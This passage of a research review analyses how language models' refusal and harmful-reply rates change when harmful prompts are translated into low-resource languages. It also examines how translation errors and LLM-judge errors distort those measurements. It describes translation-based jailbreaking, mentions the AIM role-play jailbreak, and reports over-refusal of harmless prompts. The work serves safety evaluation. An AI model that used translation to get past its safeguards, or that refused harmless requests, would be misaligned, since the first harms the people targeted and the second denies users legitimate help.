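| Amharic | 8% / 87% | 0% / 90% | 2% / 97% |
| isiXhosa | 33% / 47% | 10% / 79% | 1% / 95% |
| Igbo | 34% / 44% | 7% / 89% | 3% / 95% |
| Chichewa | 47% / 31% | 3% / 88% | 2% / 94% |
| Yoruba | 58% / 20% | 7% / 85% | 8% / 79% |

The three models are practically equal in English, so an English test would not have shown how much the two Claude models differ in Yoruba. Haiku fulfilled more than half of the Yoruba requests, about the rate that Yong, Menghini and Bach found for GPT-4 in Zulu in 2023, while Opus fulfilled 7%.

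Haiku's results also depend heavily on which low-resource languages are tested. Zhang and colleagues found that Haiku's unsafe rates, averaged over the ten MultiJail languages, were no more than 4.4%. The only African language in that set is Swahili, one of the two African languages in which Haiku did best on TukaBench. Its steep losses on TukaBench were in Hausa, isiXhosa, Igbo, Chichewa and Yoruba, none of which MultiJail covers.

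TukaBench also pairs each translated harmful prompt with a similarly worded harmless one, so researchers can compare refusals of the two.

| Refused, harmful / harmless | English | Six African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% / 41% | 52% / 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% / 46% | 89% / 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% / 72% | 93% / 59% |

The difference between Opus's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests was 48 points in both columns. GPT-5.2 refused most of the harmless prompts even in English, but its difference did not shrink either. Haiku's fell by half, from 57 points to 28. So Haiku's drop in refusals reflects a weaker ability to treat harmful and harmless requests differently in these languages, while Opus and GPT-5.2 mostly kept that ability.

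### What the deflected replies might have been

It is unclear whether models would refuse or comply with the requests they now deflect if they understood them. In Amharic, Grok fulfilled more requests and deflected fewer from one version to the next, which suggests that models would comply. Another test by Akinode and colleagues suggests that models would refuse. The team mixed English into the African-language versions of the prompts from Nigeria, as bilingual speakers often do, which made the prompts easier for the models to follow.

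| Change after mixing in English, in points | Deflected | Fulfilled | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −8.0 | −2.0 | +10.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.2 | −2.5 | +6.7 |
| Grok-4.3 | −4.9 | −0.9 | +5.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.4 | −7.9 | +23.3 |

In these averages, deflections and fulfilled requests both fell, and only refusals rose. If better understanding was the cause, the models would have refused many of the deflected requests had they understood them. But the English words may also have triggered safety training that the models received mainly in English. In that case, a model that learned better Hausa would not necessarily refuse more. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that every deflection would become a harmful reply if the model understood the request.

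### Has plain translation stopped working?

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, conclude that translating a harmful request is no longer enough to get past commercial models. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, and had people label the replies. For single requests, only DeepSeek gave harmful replies more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili.

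Marx and Dunaiski contrast these rates with one of 83.49% for ChatGPT in Swahili, taken from Deng and colleagues, and attribute the drop to better safeguards. The comparison is wrong because Deng and colleagues measured the 83.49% with the AIM role-play prompt placed before each request. Marx and Dunaiski sent plain requests, for which ChatGPT's rate in Swahili was 7.94% in 2023. DeepSeek's 13.0% is higher than that, and the other models' rates, which are below 10%, are not clearly lower. These figures don't show that safeguards have improved since 2023, although they may well have.

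The test was also small. Marx and Dunaiski kept only the prompts with the best machine translations, which left 47 from MultiJail, so one reply changes a rate by about 2 percentage points. DeepSeek's rates correspond to roughly eight harmful replies in isiZulu and six in Swahili. Language had no significant effect on whether a reply was harmful (p = 0.089), but a test with so few prompts could easily have missed a moderate effect. Every model had its lowest harmful rate in English, including DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-3-mini. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for those two model families on prompts from the same collection. Language did have a significant effect when Marx and Dunaiski counted unrelated replies as a separate category, which agrees with the rise in deflections on TukaBench.

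### Large open models in up to 60 languages

The widest comparison of languages, *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), tested open models on prompts built from two English sources. It covered 60 languages with 200 behaviours from HarmBench and 44 languages with 500 prompts from WildGuardMix, a collection with many deliberately evasive requests. It counted an attack as successful only if the model complied unsafely.

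| Unsafe compliance | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuardMix, English | WildGuardMix, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 4.3% | 10.5% |
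| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 3.2% | 14.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |

Olmo is the clearest case of a model that looks safe in English but isn't safe in other languages. Llama is less safe in English on both sets of prompts, so the reversal also occurs outside commercial models. The order of Gemma's unsafe response rates across languages depends on the prompts, as Grok's did on XSafety.

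The two columns for each source do not contain the same requests. The English figure comes from the original prompts, while the translated figure averages several reworded versions with different details filled in. Neuwinger and colleagues found that rewording alone made the WildGuardMix prompts more successful against all seven models they checked, by up to 3.7 points, so it accounts for some of the increase there. Rewording had no such effect on HarmBench, so Olmo's rise there is harder to attribute to differences in the prompts. The translated figures also average over 44 or 60 languages, from the best to the least resourced, so they can't show whether the unsafe replies are concentrated in the least resourced ones.

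Again, the low success rates of the two safest models in the table do not show how often those models refuse harmful or harmless requests. Qwen3.5-27B complied unsafely in less than 1% of cases in every column. On TukaBench, it fulfilled 5.4% of the requests in English and 7.9% in the African languages, while its refusals fell from 90.7% to 77.3%. GPT-OSS-20B has equally low success rates, but it also refused 32% of the harmless prompts that Neuwinger and colleagues derived from HarmBench, compared with 3.5% for Qwen.

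Size alone does not close the gap. The two Apertus models from the same generation, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, were equally safe on HarmBench in English, but the smaller one was safer after translation on both sets. Bigger models may carry their safety training over to more languages, which would explain the large difference between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but Anthropic may also have trained the two differently.

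## How much of the difference comes from poor translation?

Nearly all the prompts in these studies began in English, and a program or a person then translated them. A model may therefore behave differently in Yoruba partly because it received a worse version of the request. This affects comparisons between languages because machine translations are probably worse in languages with little text online. Translation programs learn largely from translated text, which is usually scarce in those languages too.

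Marx and Dunaiski measured translation quality for a set of conversations they translated with Google Translate. They translated each prompt into an African language and back into English, then compared the result with the original. The average BLEU score, which measures exact word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.67 for Afrikaans, 0.52 for Swahili, 0.50 for isiZulu and 0.48 for isiXhosa. Web share falls in roughly the same order, except that Afrikaans and Swahili are tied at 0.0095%. Afrikaans probably scores higher because it is closely related to English.

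Among better-resourced languages, translation quality does not rise with resource level. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) scored GPT-4o's translations with CometKiwi, a program that estimates quality from only the source text and the translation. Korean scored 0.83, Arabic 0.81, Vietnamese and Thai 0.79, and Chinese 0.77, although Chinese has the most text online of the five. Poor translation therefore seems to be mainly a problem for low-resource languages.

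### What a bad translation does to the rate

Suppose again that a developer has forbidden its model to explain how to repaint a garden gate. A translation of the request can go wrong in at least three ways.

Poor translation may make a forbidden request vaguer. For example, if a forbidden request to "repaint" a gate is translated as a request to "freshen up" the gate, it no longer looks forbidden, and the model may include the painting steps in general advice about gates. The model then refuses less often and gives more harmful replies.

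Poor translation may make the request unintelligible. Given "colour again door garden how", the model will probably reply with something irrelevant, so the rates of refusals and harmful replies both fall.

A poor translation may also change what the user is asking. Suppose a model must not explain how to repaint a garden gate. If the translation turns "repaint" into "close", the model explains how to close the gate, which is allowed. This too lowers the rates of both refusals and harmful replies, unless the judge compares the reply with the English original and mislabels it.

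All three errors lower the refusal rate, so a study that counts every non-refusal as a success will overstate the danger in languages with poor translations, while one that counts only harmful replies can overstate or understate it.

### Gaps between prompts and gaps between languages

Zhang and colleagues tested whether poor translation explains $\tau$, the term in their item-response model for the extra difficulty of a particular prompt in a particular language. Translations that scored higher on automatic quality measures had slightly lower $\tau$, with a correlation of about −0.10. Squaring the correlation gives the often-quoted result that translation quality explains about 1% of the variance in $\tau$.

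Native speakers also rated 945 of the MultiJail translations from 1 to 5, covering all 315 prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. Translations rated 1 or 2 had an average $\tau$ of 0.582, against 0.125 for those rated 4 or 5. This gap is compatible with the 1% because only 40 of the 945 translations were rated 1 or 2, too few to explain much of the overall variation.

The difference in $\tau$ can be turned into a rate. With the average value of $\alpha$, which is 2.72, a bad translation multiplies the odds of an unsafe reply by

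$$e^{2.72 \times (0.582 - 0.125)} \approx 3.5$$

A translation this bad would raise a prompt's rate of unsafe replies from 5% to about 15%. With 4% of translations this bad, the average rate rises by less than half a percentage point. If a third were this bad, it would rise by 3 or 4 points. This calculation is not in the paper, and it assumes that the translations caused the whole difference in $\tau$.

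Zhang and colleagues also conclude that severe mistranslations drive the most extreme gaps, but their counts support a weaker claim. Of the 50 largest gaps among the rated translations, six involved a translation rated 1 or 2, compared with about two expected by chance, and 30 involved a translation with a perfect score. In 12 of those 30, native speakers saw a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to the FBI or to American Social Security numbers.

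In the Bengali version of the most extreme prompt, which concerns car theft, the slang verb for starting a car without the key was translated as "warm", and $\tau$ was 8.2. But $\tau$ was also 7.9 in Thai, where the translation was not among the six bad ones, and above 5 in Swahili, Javanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Italian. The Bengali error therefore can't explain the gap across all seven languages. Models may have learned to refuse at the English slang word, a cue that even a good translation loses.

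The 1% is weak evidence about the effect of resource level because it describes differences between prompts within one language. If every Javanese translation were slightly worse than its Italian counterpart, the effect would appear in the item-response model as the general difficulty of Javanese ($\gamma$), not in $\tau$. The automatic quality measures were also noisy, which makes any link between translation quality and safety look weaker. Their average correlation with the native speakers' ratings was 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese. Nobody rated the Swahili or Javanese translations by hand.

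### Native speakers in place of a translation program

Marx and Dunaiski argue that translation quality is the critical factor. Besides the single requests described earlier, they tested multi-turn conversations from a collection in which people had talked English-speaking models into harmful replies. In the automated test, a script sent the machine-translated turns in order, regardless of the model's replies. In the other test, native speakers corrected the first turn and then continued the conversation themselves, with up to ten turns.

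| Harmful conversations | Automated | Native speakers | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | 15.3 | 2.8 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 20.0 | 3.7 |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 12.7 | 1.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 12.3 | 1.6 |

The headline result is a rise from 59.8% to 75.8%. The first figure is a plain average of the five languages, but the second is not and apparently gives more weight to languages with more conversations. A plain average of the native speakers' rates is 72.1%, which makes the gain about 12 points instead of 16.

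Human testers raised the harmful rate by 15.3 points in English, where no translation was needed. That was more than in any other language except Afrikaans, and more than the average of 11.5 points in the four African languages. If the English increase reflects what live testers gain by adapting to the replies, that gain is enough to explain the average increase in the African languages without any effect from better translation.

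Other details support the same conclusion. Afrikaans gained the most, even though its machine translations were the best and needed the least correction. The isiZulu testers' success rates ranged from 29% to 79%, which is hard to attribute to translation because all of them were native speakers. Better wording also did not bring the low-resource languages closer to English. The gap between English and isiXhosa was 27 points in the automated test and 30 with native speakers.

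The two tests also used different sets of models. The automated averages match whole numbers of conversations out of 385, which would be 55 with each of seven models, while the native speakers tested only three models. The Swahili result comes from one tester with about 30 conversations.

Marx and Dunaiski's second piece of evidence is a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 between translation quality and success in the automated test. Correlations that high must come from averages for a handful of languages, and the logarithm of web share correlates just as strongly with the automated success rate, at 0.97 across the four African languages (calculated from the published averages). The conversations worked less well in languages with less text, but poor translation and the models' own weakness in those languages would both produce that result. The models also gave more unrelated or nonsensical replies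 in isiXhosa and isiZulu, which fits either cause.

Poor translation may still have mattered more than this comparison can show, because the automated test used only the best translations. Marx and Dunaiski kept only the 55 of 537 conversations that scored well above average on three measures, so a native speaker had less to correct in them than in a typical machine translation.

### Checking the translations

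Marx and Dunaiski's filter has a weakness that other studies could easily repeat. It compared each translation with the average for its own language, so an isiXhosa prompt could pass with a BLEU score of about 0.60, below the Afrikaans average. The filter removed the worst translations in each language but didn't make translation quality equal across languages. Back-translation also can't show whether an error occurred in the original translation or in the translation back.

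Yoon and colleagues checked their translations more thoroughly than most. They were studying how much safety training reduces helpfulness in different languages, so they used harmless prompts that look suspicious. They scored the translations automatically with CometKiwi, then asked native speakers of Korean and Chinese to rate 50 translations each for naturalness and faithfulness. CometKiwi had scored Korean clearly higher, but faithfulness averaged 4.76 out of 5 in Korean and 4.78 in Chinese, so the automatic scores are evidently not precise enough to rank languages. The researchers also translated the models' replies into English and judged them again, which tests the judging more than the prompts. The study covered only high- and mid-resource languages, where translation is least likely to be the problem.

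Having people correct the translations is a stronger safeguard, but it doesn't guarantee good ones. Native speakers produced the MultiJail translations, but raters recruited by Zhang and colleagues found notable problems in 11% of those they checked.

Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation?*, used corrected translations in five Indian languages. Their benchmark, CompositeHarm, has 280 prompts, half from AttaQ, a set of adversarial requests that often use role-play or disguised wording, and half from MM-SafetyBench, which covers harms such as fraud and hate speech in more ordinary settings. Meta's NLLB translated the prompts, and students fluent in each language corrected the translations against the English. The table shows averages across three open models, and its last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

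| | Refused | Harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |

Harmful replies were more than four times as common in Gujarati and Kannada as in English, even after people had corrected the translated prompts, so bad translation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Shukla and colleagues give no results for the uncorrected prompts, so we can't tell how much the correction helped. They interpret the many Indian-language replies that were neither refusals nor harmful as a sign of breakdown. But such replies were just as common in English, so these results give little reason to think that the corrected prompts confused the models.

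After translation, harmful replies to the adversarial prompts rose steeply, passing 45% for Llama-3-8B in Kannada and Gujarati, while those to the ordinary-looking prompts rose less. Shukla and colleagues infer that safety training depends on recognising the form of an English attack, and that translation hides that form more than it hides the meaning. This is plausible but weakly supported. They describe the contrast mostly in words and give no rates for each kind of prompt. They also note that the MM-SafetyBench prompts mostly produced irrelevant or invented replies. That set was designed for models that read images as well as text, so some of its prompts may make little sense in any language without a picture. If they seldom produced harmful replies even before translation, that could explain the smaller rise.

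Prompts that local people write in their own language avoid translation error. But the prompts then differ between languages, so a difference in unsafe response rates may come from what the prompts ask rather than from the language. Zhang and colleagues say this limits LinguaSafe, a 12-language benchmark whose natively written prompts have no matching versions in the other languages. The TukaBench prompts from Nigeria do have matching versions, but they were written in English, so the African-language versions are still translations.

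### Translating one part of a request

Researchers can also translate only part of a request. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) split harmful requests into the phrasing used to ask and the content asked about. In the garden example, these are "explain how to" and "repaint a garden gate". They translated one part into Spanish or Chinese and left the other in English, then did the reverse with the same request. 190 requests passed their checks in every combination.

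The table shows how much more often each model refused when the words making the request were in the other language than when the harmful content was in that language.

| Difference in refusals, in points | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +5.3 | +5.3 |
| DeepSeek | +5.3 | −0.5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | +13.7 | +2.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.5 | +1.6 |

Most of the estimates suggest that translating the harmful content weakens refusal more than translating the asking words does, but only Mistral's difference in Spanish remains significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Harmful replies rose as refusals fell. Gemini gave harmful replies to 9.6% of requests with the content in Spanish and 3.7% of those with the asking words in Spanish.

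Blurring would produce this result, but so could perfect translations if models recognise harm best in English. Zhou and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by splitting the requests according to which part came back from translation more intact. For the three +5.3 differences, the sign was the same in both halves, which counts against translation quality as the main cause. But their measure compares letters, not meanings, and the harmful content was also longer, at about 14 characters in Chinese against 5 or 6 for the asking words. Spanish and Chinese are both high-resource languages, so the method has not yet been tried on low-resource languages, where it would be most useful.

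Their checks also show the risk of leaving quality control to a language model. When they used one to judge whether each assembled prompt kept the intent of the original, it rejected 24 unaltered English prompts about copyright.

### Likely size and direction in each tier

In high-resource languages, translation probably shifts the measured rates by no more than a percentage point or two. In the 2023 studies of GPT-4, rates in Italian and Chinese were similar whether Google Translate or native speakers had translated the prompts, although the studies also used different prompts and judges.

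The same comparison suggests a slightly larger effect in the middle tier. With Google Translate, the unsafe rate hardly changed in Arabic but about doubled in Thai. A bias of a few points, probably upwards, would be enough to change the order of mid-resource languages with similar rates.

Poor translation biases measured unsafe response rates most in low-resource languages, and the direction of the bias depends on what a study counts as unsafe. When a study counts harmful replies, translations that make requests vaguer raise the rate and translations that garble them lower it, so it is uncertain whether poor translation raises or lowers the rate overall.

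Poor translation almost certainly makes models look less safe than they are when safety is measured by refusals. We can roughly limit the size of this effect by comparing models that received the same translations. In the 23-language study, Gemma refused 86% of the harmful requests in Swahili and hardly any of the harmless ones, so most of the translations must have been recognisably harmful. Qwen's refusal rate on the same harmful requests was 63 percentage points below its average in high-resource languages. Even if every request that Gemma failed to refuse was badly translated, that would explain only about 14 of those points. Across all six low-resource languages, Gemma failed to refuse about 30% of the requests, so by the same reasoning translation explains at most about half of Qwen's 57-point shortfall. The true share is probably well below that, because Gemma must also have failed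 to refuse some requests that were translated well. The limit would be too low only if many translations were clear enough for Gemma but misled a model with a weaker grasp of the language.

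## How much of the difference comes from errors in judging the replies?

A judge can label a harmless reply harmful, or it can miss a harmful one. If it made each mistake equally often in every language, the measured gaps between languages would shrink, but no new ones would appear. However, most judges are language models, which probably make more mistakes in languages with little training text. Uneven mistakes can create, exaggerate or hide a gap between two languages.

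### How errors change the measured rate

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of truly harmful replies that it labels harmful. Its *specificity* is the share of truly harmless replies that it labels harmless. Together with the true unsafe response rate, they determine the rate that a study observes:

$$\text{observed} = \text{true} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

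The first term is the harmful replies the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 5% of requests in both English and a low-resource language, and the judge is accurate in English but less accurate in the other language. The table uses invented error rates to show how the judge would label 10,000 replies in each language.

| | English | Low-resource language |
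|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Harmful replies | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful replies that the judge catches | 475 | 375 |
| False alarms | 190 | 1,140 |
| Observed unsafe rate | 6.7% | 15.2% |

The observed rate is more than twice as high in the low-resource language, although the model behaved identically in both languages. False alarms cause the whole gap. When 95% of replies are harmless, even a modest error rate on them produces more false alarms than there are harmful replies.

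At high unsafe rates, judging errors make models look safer than they are. With the weaker judge, a true rate of 60% would appear as about 50%, because missed harmful replies would outnumber false alarms. The two errors cancel at a true rate of about 32%, and below that this judge makes models look less safe than they are.

A team that knows its judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

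$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} - (1 - \text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For the low-resource language, this gives (0.1515 − 0.12) / 0.63, or 5%, as it should. But a weaker judge makes the denominator smaller, which magnifies any error in the observed rate. Dividing by 0.63 makes such an error 1.6 times as large. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, the denominator would be 0.1 and the error would become ten times as large. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the labels contain no information about harm and the formula has no solution.

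The team must also estimate the judge's error rates from a limited number of human-labelled replies. In the example, the corrected rate would be 9.3% if the specificity were 0.91 instead of 0.88, and 0.3% if it were 0.85. Estimating specificity to within 3 points, with 95% confidence, would take about 450 replies that people had labelled harmless. Safety studies that checked their judges rarely had that many in a single language.

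### Agreement with native speakers in six African languages

Akinode and colleagues checked the TukaBench judge, GPT-4.1, on 1,500 replies from five models, 250 in each of six languages. Three native speakers of each language sorted the replies into the benchmark's three categories (refused, fulfilled and deflected), and the team compared the judge's label with the majority's. They left out replies on which all three speakers disagreed, which probably raised the judge's agreement with the majority, since those replies must have been among the hardest to classify.

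They also tested two newer judges, Gemini 3.5 and Opus 5, on the same replies. The last column below is calculated from the native speakers' labels. It shows roughly how often a judge would match those labels if it gave every reply that language's most common label.

| Agreement with native speakers | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Opus 5 | Always the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% | 62% |
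| Hausa | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% | 48% |
| Chichewa | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% | 42% |
| Yoruba | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% | 39% |
| Igbo | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% | 51% |
| Amharic | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% | 63% |
| Average | 65.1% | 69.5% | 68.2% | |

In Amharic, none of the three judges did better than labelling every reply a deflection. The newer judges did better than GPT-4.1 on average, and their best and worst languages were about 13 points apart, compared with 23 for GPT-4.1. But they did worse than GPT-4.1 in Swahili, so replacing the judge would change the comparison between languages as well as the average.

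The judge's agreement with native speakers also depends on which model wrote the replies. In Igbo, GPT-4.1 agreed with them on 72% of Grok-4's replies but only 45% of GPT-4o's.

These percentages do not give the judge's sensitivity and specificity, because a judge that confuses refusals with deflections can still count harmful replies correctly. The native speakers' labels are a better guide to the direction of the judge's errors. The next table compares them with GPT-4.1's labels for the prompts from Nigeria, averaged over GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-3.2. The native speakers labeled replies to 50 prompts and GPT-4.1 labeled replies to 343, so the two sets of labels do not cover the same replies.

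| | Refused, by GPT-4.1 | Refused, by native speakers | Fulfilled, by GPT-4.1 | Fulfilled, by native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 65.6% | 58.0% | 23.3% | 31.5% |
| Hausa | 61.9% | 39.5% | 21.7% | 50.0% |
| Chichewa | 55.7% | 29.0% | 22.2% | 48.0% |
| Yoruba | 53.3% | 22.0% | 21.9% | 35.0% |
| Igbo | 57.0% | 20.0% | 24.8% | 26.5% |
| Amharic | 43.4% | 14.5% | 15.3% | 24.5% |

Native speakers found fewer refusals than GPT-4.1 did in every language, but only 8 points fewer in Swahili and 22 to 37 points fewer in the others. The 50 prompts were the same in every language, so even if they were harder to refuse than the rest, that alone can hardly explain why the difference was so much smaller in Swahili. More probably, GPT-4.1 labelled many replies as refusals that native speakers did not, most often in the languages it handles least well. If so, its errors hid much of the drop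 in refusals. From Swahili to Amharic, refusals fell by 22 points according to GPT-4.1 and by 44 according to native speakers.

GPT-4.1's errors may also explain why TukaBench's fulfilment rates on the prompts from Nigeria were so similar across languages. When native speakers judged the replies, the rates ranged from about 25% in Amharic to 50% in Hausa. Their check did not include English, so it can't be used to correct the gap between English and the African languages.

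### What pooled agreement hides

Raw agreement can be high just because one label is very common. If 95 of 100 replies are harmless, a judge that labels everything harmless agrees with people 95% of the time and never catches a harmful reply. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge and the people use each label. In this example both are 0.95, so kappa is 0.

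Raw agreement and kappa can rank languages differently. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), a native speaker of each of three languages scored 400 replies for harm from 1 to 5. GPT-4o gave the same score as the native speaker to 85% of the English replies, 81% of the Chinese replies and 78% of the Hindi replies. But when agreement was measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, it was lowest in English (0.720, against 0.734 in Hindi and 0.746 in Chinese).

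Neither measure helps much if a study reports it only for all languages combined. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's judgments with those of two of the authors on 300 replies, 30 in each language. Kappa was 0.80 to 0.83, and they agreed on whether a reply was safe 93.2% to 96.6% of the time. If GPT-5.2 had agreed with a human rater on 29 of 30 replies in nine languages but only 20 of 30 in Javanese, pooled agreement would still have been 93.7%, within the reported range. Even separate figures would be rough with 30 replies per language. If the judge agreed on 27 of them, its true agreement could plausibly be anywhere between about 73% and 98%.

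The human labels were also least reliable in the languages where the judge was most likely to fail. Native speakers evaluated the Chinese, Thai and Bengali replies, while the evaluators used Google Translate for the other foreign languages, including Swahili and Javanese. Zhang and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.959 in English. This is far above the pooled kappa, which suggests that agreement was lower in the other languages. They nevertheless take their checks as evidence against an English-centred bias in the judge.

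The judge's errors are still unlikely to account for Grok's higher unsafe rate in English. If Grok's true rate in Bengali had matched its English rate of 22.0%, GPT-5.2 would have had to miss about 44% of the harmful Bengali replies to produce the observed 12.3%. An error rate that high should have shown up even in a small check, particularly one with a native Bengali speaker. For the safer model families, with unsafe rates of about 2% to 7%, the judge's disagreement with people was about as large as the rates themselves, so differences of a point or two between languages are weak evidence of a real difference.

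*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with people's on 600 replies, which gives some idea of the direction of the judge's errors. They agreed on 92.5% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.787. The judge's F1 score for refusals, which combines the share of its refusal labels that were right with the share of true refusals that it found, was 0.835. These figures imply that the judge and the people agreed that about 114 replies were refusals and about 441 were not, and disagreed on 45. Most of the 45 were false refusals, so the judge wrongly labelled as refusals between 5% and 9% of the replies that people had not labelled that way.

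False refusals matter most where true refusals are rare. At those error rates, they could make up from half to nearly all of Llama's 9.8% refusal rate in Amharic. They also shrink the measured gap between tiers. If the judge made errors at the same rate in every language, the true fall in refusals from high- to low-resource languages would be at least 48 points, not the measured 44. Judging errors could explain the whole fall only if GPT-4o-mini missed about half of the true refusals in low-resource languages. In the check, it missed at most a sixth of true refusals, but that figure is pooled over languages, so the share could be much higher in any one language.

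### Judging the original or a translation

Translating replies into English before judging them avoids the judge's errors in reading the original language but introduces translation errors. A translation program may make a garbled reply look sensible or garble a clear one.

Nawal and colleagues measured how much scores change when replies are translated into English before being judged. They gave 296 harmful requests in seven languages to models that can fetch a web page before answering. GPT-4o scored each reply, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. For four low-resource languages, the team used Meta's NLLB to translate a sample of replies into English, and GPT-4o scored the translations by the same rules. The sample had roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies by design, so the share of harmful replies in it is not the models' actual unsafe rate.

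| Language of the request | Replies | Harmful, judged in the original | Harmful, judged in translation | Same label both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 163 | 46.6% | 57.1% | 72.4% |
| Swahili | 148 | 51.4% | 58.8% | 83.1% |
| Lao | 75 | 49.3% | 58.7% | 82.7% |
| Haitian Creole | 76 | 48.7% | 51.3% | 94.7% |

In all four languages, the judge found more harm in the translated replies than in the originals, though the increase was statistically significant only in Igbo and Swahili. The judge may have missed harmful content in the original replies, or the translations may have made broken text look like usable help. Judging Igbo replies in translation rather than in the original could therefore widen the reported gap with English by about 10 points.

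Using a second translation program didn't show which labels were right. On a smaller sample of the Igbo replies, GPT-4o gave the NLLB and Microsoft translations the same label only 72.6% of the time, about the same rate as between the original reply and either translation. It gave all three versions the same label in 60.3% of cases in Igbo and 75.7% in Swahili. Much of the disagreement was about borderline replies. When the team counted only scores of 4 or more as harmful, agreement between the original and the NLLB translation rose to at least 89.9% in both languages.

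In all four languages, Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled fewer of the original replies harmful than GPT-4o did. The two judges agreed on 86.4% of replies in Swahili and 72.7% in Lao. GPT-4o's labels for the original replies therefore look too lenient compared with its labels for the translations, but too strict compared with Gemini's. Nawal and colleagues had no native speakers to check the labels in these four languages, so it isn't known which set is most accurate.

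A comparison can still be correct when individual labels are unreliable. Nawal and colleagues also gave four commercial models English requests and pages in another language, and required them to answer either in English or in the page's language. Answering in the page's language raised the share of harmful replies from 50.3% to 57.4% when GPT-4o judged the originals, from 50.3% to 56.3% when it judged English translations of the non-English answers, and from 48.7% to 54.1% when GPT-5.5 judged the originals. The increase was 5 to 7 percentage points with all three methods. This agreement is better evidence than any one result alone, though judges that share a bias would also agree on a wrong answer.

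### How often researchers check the judge

Checks of model judges in low-resource languages are also rare outside safety research. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched the main archive of computational-linguistics papers and found 33 that used a model to judge output in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 checked the judge against people or reference answers in at least one language, but some did so only in a language such as English, where the judge's reliability was least in doubt. Fifteen relied on judges from a single model family. Only four of the 33 papers dealt with safety or toxicity, and three of those did not check the judge.

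Scores also vary with the wording of the judge's instructions. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) had four open models rate the quality of texts in 27 languages from 1 to 5, with up to nine versions of the instructions. For translations into high-resource languages, the judges agreed moderately on which instructions produced higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.46), but for low-resource languages they hardly agreed (0.04). Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score for the same texts by 0.83 and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. The models rated quality, not harm, so the size of the effect may not carry over to safety. Still, a team that tunes its judge's instructions in English has little reason to expect them to work equally well in low-resource languages such as Yoruba.

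### What a sound study would report

A sound study would report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each language, including English, with the number of replies and margin of error for each figure. Native speakers would label the original replies without seeing the judge's labels, and the study would report how often those speakers disagreed. If the study also counts refusals and deflections, readers need a full table of human labels against judge labels for each language, because a single agreement figure doesn't show which categories the judge confuses.

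If 5% of replies are harmful, a team that checks the judge on a random sample of 300 will see only about 15 harmful ones, too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity. The team can instead check a larger share of the replies that the judge labelled harmful, then weight the results to match the full set. It still has to check many of the replies labelled harmless, because any harmful replies that the judge missed are among them.

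With those figures, the team can publish corrected rates next to the observed ones, with margins of error that include uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. In languages where the judge is too inaccurate for a useful correction, native speakers would have to label enough replies to estimate the unsafe rate directly. Akinode and colleagues paid their annotators $0.20 per reply. At that rate, having three people each label 500 replies would cost $300 per language.

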